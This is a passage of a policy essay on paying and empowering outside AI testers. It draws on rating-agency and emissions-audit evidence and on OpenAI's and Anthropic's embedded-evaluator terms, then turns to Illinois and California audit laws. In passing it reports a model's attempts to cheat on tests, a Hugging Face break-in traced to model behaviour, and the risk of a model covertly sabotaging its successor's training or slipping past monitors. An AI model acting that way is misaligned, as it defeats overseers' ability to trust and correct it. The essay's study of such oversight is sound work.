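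While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it lowered the bonds' interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. But as the incentive model predicts, S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

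Higher ratings aren't always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because S&P had better information. One possible reason is that issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. AI developers might do the same with testers they choose, which would be an advantage of the developer-pays model.

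Both findings can be true, since an agency can get better at ranking bonds while grading all of them a little generously. An investor comparing bonds may care mostly about the ranking, but a regulator that treats a certificate as a pass also needs the grades to be right.

More recent evidence supports the conflict-of-interest explanation. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments made from bundles of loans. Inside a single rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid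 agency probably had more business at stake.

A rating agency's concern for its reputation can counter the incentive to please the issuers who pay it. If investors stop trusting the agency, its ratings are worth little to those issuers. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P and the prices of the issuers' bonds. An agency that wanted to please an important client might delay a downgrade, and the bond's price would then fall well before the rating did. They concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

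This is the strongest study supporting the developer-pays model, but it predates the 2008 crisis, when agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments. It also covers a market in which investors watch prices every day and defaults eventually expose bad ratings.

Competition can weaken the effect of reputation. Becker and Milbourn (2009) studied the growth of a third credit rating agency in a market that two had dominated. As it grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely tied to bond yields, which suggests that the ratings contained less information.

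A tester can also use its good reputation to do favours for clients. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a second paper on Gujarat, found that some auditors did good work even under the old rules. These auditors seemed to earn more, both for audits and as consultants, though the estimates are imprecise. Their clients also incurred fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The paper suggests that good auditors survived by using their reputation to shield selected clients from scrutiny. If so, an auditor could be honest in most of its reports and still sell protection to a few clients. A respected AI tester's approval would be especially valuable to a developer that wanted to hide problems.

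Removing the conflict of interest may not be enough to make a tester accurate. In the self-published paper *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business from issuers who shop around, but argues that critics are wrong to expect better ratings just from ending that incentive. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this, since it added checks and pay for accuracy as well as taking away the plants' choice of tester.

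### Emissions tests in New York

Drivers in New York State choose which licensed private station tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 stations to find out whether stations do this.

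Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so this means stations pass about one more of every 100 cars that should fail. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the cars' mileage, age, make and model and for the neighbourhood.

Busy areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, and this study had no random assignment. But several comparisons point to competition for customers:

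- Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or a power company, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.
- The effect was larger for cars whose results a mechanic could more easily manipulate by clearing fault codes from the on-board computer.
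- New stations, which have few customers and a high risk of closing, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

The test fee was too small to explain this, but most stations also repair cars, and a driver may spend more than $2,000 a year on service and repairs. Bennett and colleagues found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, so a station that failed a car risked losing work worth far more than the test fee. Penalties were uncommon. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, in a market with thousands of stations.

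A fixed fee does not stop customers from rewarding lenient testers if they still choose the tester and can buy other services from it. Any AI testing plan that caps or standardises fees but lets developers choose their tester would have the same problem.

### How far this carries over to AI

None of these industries closely resembles AI testing, where there are few clients, standards are unsettled, and findings are hard to check afterwards.

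A tester of frontier models may depend on one or two developers, so losing a client could hurt it far more than losing one of many drivers would hurt a New York station. Having so few clients also means the tester has less to lose if it is exposed. In the model, a tester with two clients worth $8 million each could lose at most $16 million in business, far less than the $48 million needed to keep it honest.

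The shortage of testers gives a good one some bargaining power, but only if the developer has to get tested. If testing is voluntary, a developer can stop hiring testers after a harsh report.

If licensing schemes succeed, there will be more testers, and the findings on ratings and emissions suggest that this could make leniency worse. That is a problem for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, which rely on the government to catch lenient regulators. New York's emissions testing stations were lenient even though they were licensed and inspected.

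Pollution auditing and AI testing differ even more in their standards. A Gujarat auditor measured airborne particles against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so it was clear when a report was false. AI evaluations usually have no such limit. METR got two very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same test by using different scoring rules. A tester that wanted to please a developer could choose the rule that suited the developer better and explain the choice without writing anything false. It might not notice its own bias. In this respect AI testing is closer to credit rating, which also depends on judgement, than to measuring airborne particles.

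Back-checks would catch some kinds of misconduct more easily in AI testing than in Gujarat's pollution audits. Pollution can change within days, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second tester can run the same questions on it months later. This would expose a tester that misreported its scores, but not one that chose weak tests, because the repeat would be just as weak. To catch weak tests, the second tester would have to design its own, and two competent teams might then get different results without any misconduct.

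The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would therefore also examine the quality of the work. It would review a random sample of each tester's assignments, along with high-consequence evaluations and cases that drew credible complaints. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the tester would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

Without such checks, a false pass might come to light only after a disaster, which may never happen. If the chance of detection in the model falls from 5% to 0.5%, the necessary penalty rises to $480 million. No specialist AI tester has nearly that much to lose, and a court can't collect money a tester doesn't have. Larger fines would therefore deter little more, and a government would do better to raise the chance of detection or reduce what the tester stands to lose by being honest.

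The people doing the testing also differ. Gujarat's auditors were selling paperwork for less than the measurements would have cost. Many AI evaluators work at non-profits and chose the job because they worry about the technology. They are probably already far more honest than the auditors in the control group, which leaves less room for improvement. The 80% reduction in false reports is therefore a poor guide to what the same changes would achieve in AI. But several testers are now raising investment and selling services, and the incentives will matter more as the field becomes more like an ordinary industry.

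### The missing study of AI testers

No published study appears to have compared AI testers' findings when the developer pays with their findings when someone else pays. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

The closest thing to direct evidence is a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which modelled six AI developers, their customers, funders and a regulator over 40 simulated months. In one version, the organisation that scores the models became a business, and developers paid it for each attempt at a test. They could make up to ten attempts and kept the best score. Paying developers also got early information about how a new test weighted different skills.

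In two runs with language models making the decisions, the gap between a model's published score and how well it satisfied its customers grew by about 0.01, on a scale where typical scores were around 0.7. Two runs provide very little evidence about the size of the effect, and Dave and colleagues present their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. The researchers built in the repeated attempts and the early information, and the simulated evaluator never decided to be lenient, so the runs show how those advantages might affect scores but not whether payment leads a tester to grant them.

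An analysis by Singh and others, cited by Dave and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A developer can raise its score by publishing only the best of several attempts, even if the tester is honest. Suppose chance makes a model's score vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten attempts will then average about 3 points above the model's true level. The remedy is to publish every attempt, regardless of who pays for the testing.

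Comparing METR with testers that charge developers wouldn't show whether payment changes the findings either. METR depends on developers for access, and Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators who work by invitation can face limits on what they report even when developers don't pay them. The organisations also differ in skill, methods and the kinds of risk they study.

A better experiment would give the same stored model to two qualified testers, one chosen and paid by the developer and one assigned and paid by a fund. Experts could then judge both reports without knowing which tester wrote each one. Because there are only about five frontier developers, the organisers would need to repeat this with many models, probably over several years, to separate the effect of payment from ordinary differences between testers.

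## What testers may see and publish

METR took no fee for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed in a note at the start of the report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also supplied most of the material METR examined, including a setup guide for outside testers.

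The developer decides whether a tester gets access, what it may examine and what it may publish, so an unpaid tester can depend on the developer about as much as a paid one does. This dependence is the source of the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California senators, as CalMatters reported. A tester in this position can still publish unwelcome findings. For example, OpenAI approved a report that described its model's attempts to cheat.

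### AVERI's four assurance levels

How far anyone can rely on a tester's conclusion depends largely on what the tester saw. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few key staff | Finds glaring problems in that system; takes the company's statements largely on trust |
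| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of important systems, samples of training and test records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Finds sloppiness and broken promises in the areas examined; could miss long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, authority to examine any decision, continuous access to internal messages about safety | Finds most concealment |
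| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Finds deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model it examined was the one customers were using. AAL-4 draws on arms control, where inspections must satisfy a country that expects its rival to cheat.

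Brundage and colleagues wanted AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought auditors could already reach AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, rising to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

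The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about its developer. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who finds the flagship product well controlled may never see the riskier tool that staff use every day. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "portfolio blindness".

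The scale also has rules about money, but they tighten more slowly than the rules about access. An AAL-1 auditor only has to make the usual disclosures about conflicts of interest. An AAL-2 auditor needs several sources of income and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. AAL-3 is the first level at which the payment must come from someone other than the audited company. A tester that refuses a fee therefore doesn't move up the scale if its access stays the same. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on remote access to the model and a questionnaire, looks like AAL-1.

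### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, along with the principles behind them. It offers every tester compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. It promises that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but OpenAI can still choose a different tester after an unfavourable one.

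The publication terms give OpenAI more direct control. A tester may use its work for research and academic publication if the use is noncommercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the publication clause doesn't limit refusal to those grounds.

"Confidential information" includes the contract's terms, any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the tester wants to publish, and whatever the tester discovered by using that model. A tester that finds something alarming in an unreleased model therefore needs permission to reveal it, and if OpenAI never releases the model, the finding can stay secret. In another excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. If three generations of frontier models appear each year, as Lionel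 Tarassenko's estimate implies, the tested model would by then be about six generations old.

In practice, OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research, and the security testing firm Irregular. It has also given some testers access to early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' raw reasoning. Testers working under these contracts could do useful work and often publish it.

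OpenAI also decides what kind of work to ask for. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible so that it could estimate the worst an attacker could do. It asked outsiders only to review this method, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat it. OpenAI made changes in response to the reviewers' comments, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest, so readers can judge the rejections.

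### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz recounts that on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman called this "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

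Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside testers within the developer. Like METR, it objects to testing only the model that a developer is about to release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things that can't be tested remotely, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its agents and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

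*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the AI governance research institute GovAI nine days after Altman's pledge, describes more fully what such access could involve. Evaluators would work with the developer's systems, staff and documents. They would assess at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment, meaning whether they do what the developer intends. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

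Employee-level access doesn't correspond neatly to any AAL. Employees read colleagues' messages and hear about problems over lunch, so they learn things that nobody planned to show them. But an ordinary employee can't demand to examine any decision in the company, as an AAL-3 auditor could. Taken literally, the pledges promised much of the visibility an AAL-3 auditor would have, but not that authority.

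### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its four embedded testers on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, one of the testers, gives the fullest public account of the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest of the projects.

| Tester | Scope | Length | Access | Payment | Redaction and publication |
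|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, some unreleased; training and monitoring records; approved staff | Unclear; Apollo defends taking fees | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Unclear | Versions of the model saved during that run, and records of its behaviour | No fee, under METR's own rules | Unclear |
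| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, past results and safety documents | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

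Apollo's project comes closest to AAL-2. It lasts for months, and the team can compare what happened in training with how models behave in tests and inside the company. But an AAL-2 auditor would also interview people in security, policy and product, and look at the company's practices more broadly. Transluce's six-week project fits AAL-1, although Transluce will receive safety documents and many past transcripts, the kind of evidence an AAL-2 auditor would use.

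METR's assessment is in-depth but covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but finding nothing wrong there would be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face incident as its example. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the week it announced the agreements, alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. The analysis METR requested would have helped outsiders judge claims like that. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

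Goodfire's work is harder to classify as a check on OpenAI. Its researchers will help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer.

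Under the agreements, none of the four testers will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. That check is an important part of an auditor's job, and finding gaps between policy and practice is one of the main differences between AAL-2 and AAL-1. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its promise under the White House Accord, which calls for an outsider to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Apollo's question about detection covers part of that, and METR's second assessment could cover more.

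### Talking to staff

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four testers seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the testers can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would discourage the employees a tester would most want to hear from, those who have noticed a problem and don't want a manager to know they raised it.

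Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information, and a careful auditor would look for confirmation anyway. But OpenAI can decline to confirm something true. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

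Transluce has agreed to let OpenAI approve its staff, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's.

### Redaction and the right to report it

The November terms improve on the 2025 contracts in one respect, by letting both Apollo Research and Transluce tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency". Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

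If testers may disclose that a developer blocked their report, readers know how many reports are missing. Suppose 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and the developer quietly blocks half of those 20 reports. Readers see 90 reports, of which only 10 (11%) describe a serious problem. If testers disclose the blocked reports, readers can tell that between 10 and 20 of the 100 assessments found a serious problem. They still can't tell whether a report was blocked to hide a problem or to protect a genuine trade secret.

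The full version of Transluce's findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the board and sometimes for regulators. The committee could act on a finding that the public never sees, but because it is part of OpenAI's own governance, outsiders have to trust that it would.

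The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend than ordinary redaction. Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise in models the public can't use. Transluce will be able to examine at least one such model but can't publish even a general result about it. A narrower rule could have let Transluce describe the problem while hiding details that would help a competitor.

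### Security and confidentiality

OpenAI has secrets to protect, and its stated grounds for withholding information from Apollo are technical infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper access for auditors, note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Privacy law can restrict who may see some training data, and export controls can bar certain foreign nationals from technical information. Developers may also worry that a tester who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another.

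Other industries let outsiders examine confidential evidence under restrictions. Before a merger, the buyer may send a "clean team" to read the seller's confidential files in a closed environment and keep that team out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises, using monitored, developer-owned devices, with different auditors seeing different parts of the business. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce already includes on-site work, company devices and vetted staff.

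These precautions make theft harder, so they weaken security as a reason for keeping the scope narrow. Once OpenAI has vetted six people and given them its own laptops, letting them interview a security engineer adds little risk of a stolen model. Slack is harder, because a single search could turn up acquisition plans or personal matters that have nothing to do with safety. Access to the safety teams' channels would be a reasonable compromise. Brundage and colleagues ask for something like it only at AAL-3, which they didn't expect to be practical before 2027. OpenAI's refusal in a first pilot is therefore consistent with their timetable, though it conflicts with what Altman promised.

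OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, wrote that testers are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also pointed out that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Testers can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

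Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the investigators examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. According to Mowshowitz, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. Calvin's view seems about right for these pilots, which no law required. Whether they lead to anything more depends on OpenAI's goodwill, unless legislators give testers a right of access.

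### Anthropic's arrangements

The access described when Anthropic chose Accenture in September was much closer to Anthropic's pledge, since Accenture is supposed to have the kind of access an employee has. The best evidence of what outsiders have actually been able to do at Anthropic comes from METR, which spent several months there on what its staff call a "deep-access investigation".

METR's report examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

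Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic evidently let METR investigate an important question about the whole company and publish an answer that critics could use.

But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR disclosed that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Even a tester with deep access can't share all the evidence behind its judgement, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the support behind one of the report's most alarming conclusions. People who already distrusted METR would have little reason to change their minds.

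On this question, METR's work at Anthropic had roughly the length and depth of an AAL-2 audit. But it was a single investigation, and GovAI recommends continuous assessment. At OpenAI, most of the embedded work was only beginning in December. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether this justified the dismissals.

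Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers, recalls that in the week of the dismissal, testers were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Balesni asked colleagues why those talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from that promise, and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

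Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the access terms. Judging whether the dismissals were fair would require knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether the recipients were already allowed to see similar material. A company that gives outsiders access needs rules about what its staff may tell them.

The dismissals could still make embedded testing less effective. An OpenAI employee who talks to Apollo or Transluce now has to judge how candid the company will allow them to be, knowing that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with an outside safety partner. The safest course is to answer only the questions asked. Testers would then get the documents they request but miss problems they did not know to ask about.

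## What US law asks of private testers

OpenAI could set the terms of its November agreements because no law gave the testers a right of access. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show it the documents it needs. California passed two laws in September 2026 about who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to be audited. The FRONTIER Act, which would create a national system of audits and licensed testers, was still a bill in December.

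These measures use private testers' reports in different ways. Illinois requires developers to obtain one. Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would also go to a federal official, who could act on them. California lets courts consider an audit in lawsuits over harm from AI.

### Illinois's yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a published safety framework and to have an audit both start a year later. Because these duties start together, the first auditors will have to wait until there is a record of compliance to examine.

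The audit duty in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its main duties under the Act. The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The auditor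 must also assess the developer's internal controls, and describe and explain any material departure from the rules.

The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer decides what to promise on each. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises, but has much less basis for finding fault if the promises were weak.

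Nobody licenses the auditors, but the law requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by hiring a few evaluators or using a specialist subcontractor. No official approves a developer's choice of auditor in advance, but the attorney general could argue afterwards that the auditor was unqualified and that the developer had therefore not had a proper audit.

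Under the Act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment, or its size, depend on the results. The Act expressly allows an ordinary fee. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers an auditor that also sells the developer consulting work, or one that accepts free model credits. The Act also sets no minimum term or rotation schedule for auditors, so a developer can replace one after a bad report.

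Auditors will have a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This is an improvement on having access only at the developer's invitation. But the Act refers only to materials, so auditors might still need the developer's agreement to interview staff or run their own tests on a model. The developer can also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying.

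Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If those officials ask for the report, the developer may black out trade secrets and details that affect security. The Act gives them no right to the full text, but any unredacted copy they receive is exempt from public-records requests. The developer must keep a complete copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

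Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the audit and framework rules. A company that has no audit or doesn't follow its own framework can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Still, an auditor who lists the promises a developer has broken may be giving the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case against the auditor's own client.

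A favourable report satisfies the developer's duty to be audited but gives it no immunity or other legal benefit. The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so people harmed by a model can still sue under those laws, though not under the Act itself.

New York's legislature put a similar audit requirement into the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, but the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither New York's law nor SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, has an equivalent to the Illinois audit.

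### California's register of auditors

California, by contrast, regulated auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 lets the agency designate some of them as IVOs.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" after 1 January 2029 begins unless they have registered (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires would count, but measuring how long a task a model can complete, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, probably wouldn't. Many technical evaluators may therefore never need to register for the work they do now.

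Registration mostly requires disclosure. The auditor supplies its name, its certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure explaining why its methods are trustworthy. The agency then issues a number and publishes the information, with a statement that the state doesn't endorse the auditor. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary skills but doesn't provide for an examination before they start.

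The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie by itself.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
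- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

The ban on auditing one's own work could matter a good deal in AI. For example, if Goodfire built a monitoring tool for OpenAI's training runs, it probably couldn't later conduct a covered audit of that tool.

The rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients became much weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. Earlier versions barred an auditor from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is over, so an auditor hoping for a well-paid job at a developer would still have a reason to be lenient.

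The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The Government Operations Agency oversees other auditors. It can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to correct or contest the problem, and it can refer them to the attorney general. An audit firm may not stop its employees from reporting misconduct or punish them for doing so.

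AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its report to the client, but doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for ten years, and the agency can obtain information it reasonably needs when it investigates a complaint. Officials may therefore learn of a serious finding only if somebody complains about the auditor.

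### Voluntary designation and the governor's order

The legislature passed SB 813 after an August essay from the Institute for Law & AI had treated it as a failed bill. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher tier of state-vetted auditors, called IVOs. To become an IVO, an organisation must apply to the agency with evidence of its competence and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical skill, and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

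Those companies will usually pay for an IVO's work. SB 813 lets the IVO charge them "reasonable market rates" but bars it from accepting terms that link payment to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO on grounds that include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

Testers don't have to seek designation, and developers don't have to hire designated testers. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its governance or funding, but the report doesn't cover what it found at particular companies. SB 813 alone does not require an IVO to tell the state about a dangerous flaw it discovers.

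To limit duplicate work, the law requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies obtained to satisfy substantially similar requirements elsewhere. A developer might therefore be able to use its Illinois audit in California also, if the audit covered the subjects California requires.

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* lists the new deadlines for the agency's work.

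| Step | Date in the statute | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and application rules for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Set up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered auditors from doing covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

So the register should be open for about 13 months before anyone has to join it. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order also told officials to recommend by 16 November whether state law should put IVOs inside frontier labs, and whether it should require outside checks of developers' safety frameworks and risk reports and an emergency shutdown mechanism for frontier models. The Government Operations Agency responded with its November report, which recommends compulsory testing.

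### What a California audit is worth in court

Legislators turned SB 813, originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, into a plan for certifying AI models. Over several drafts, they steadily reduced how much a certificate would help a company in court.

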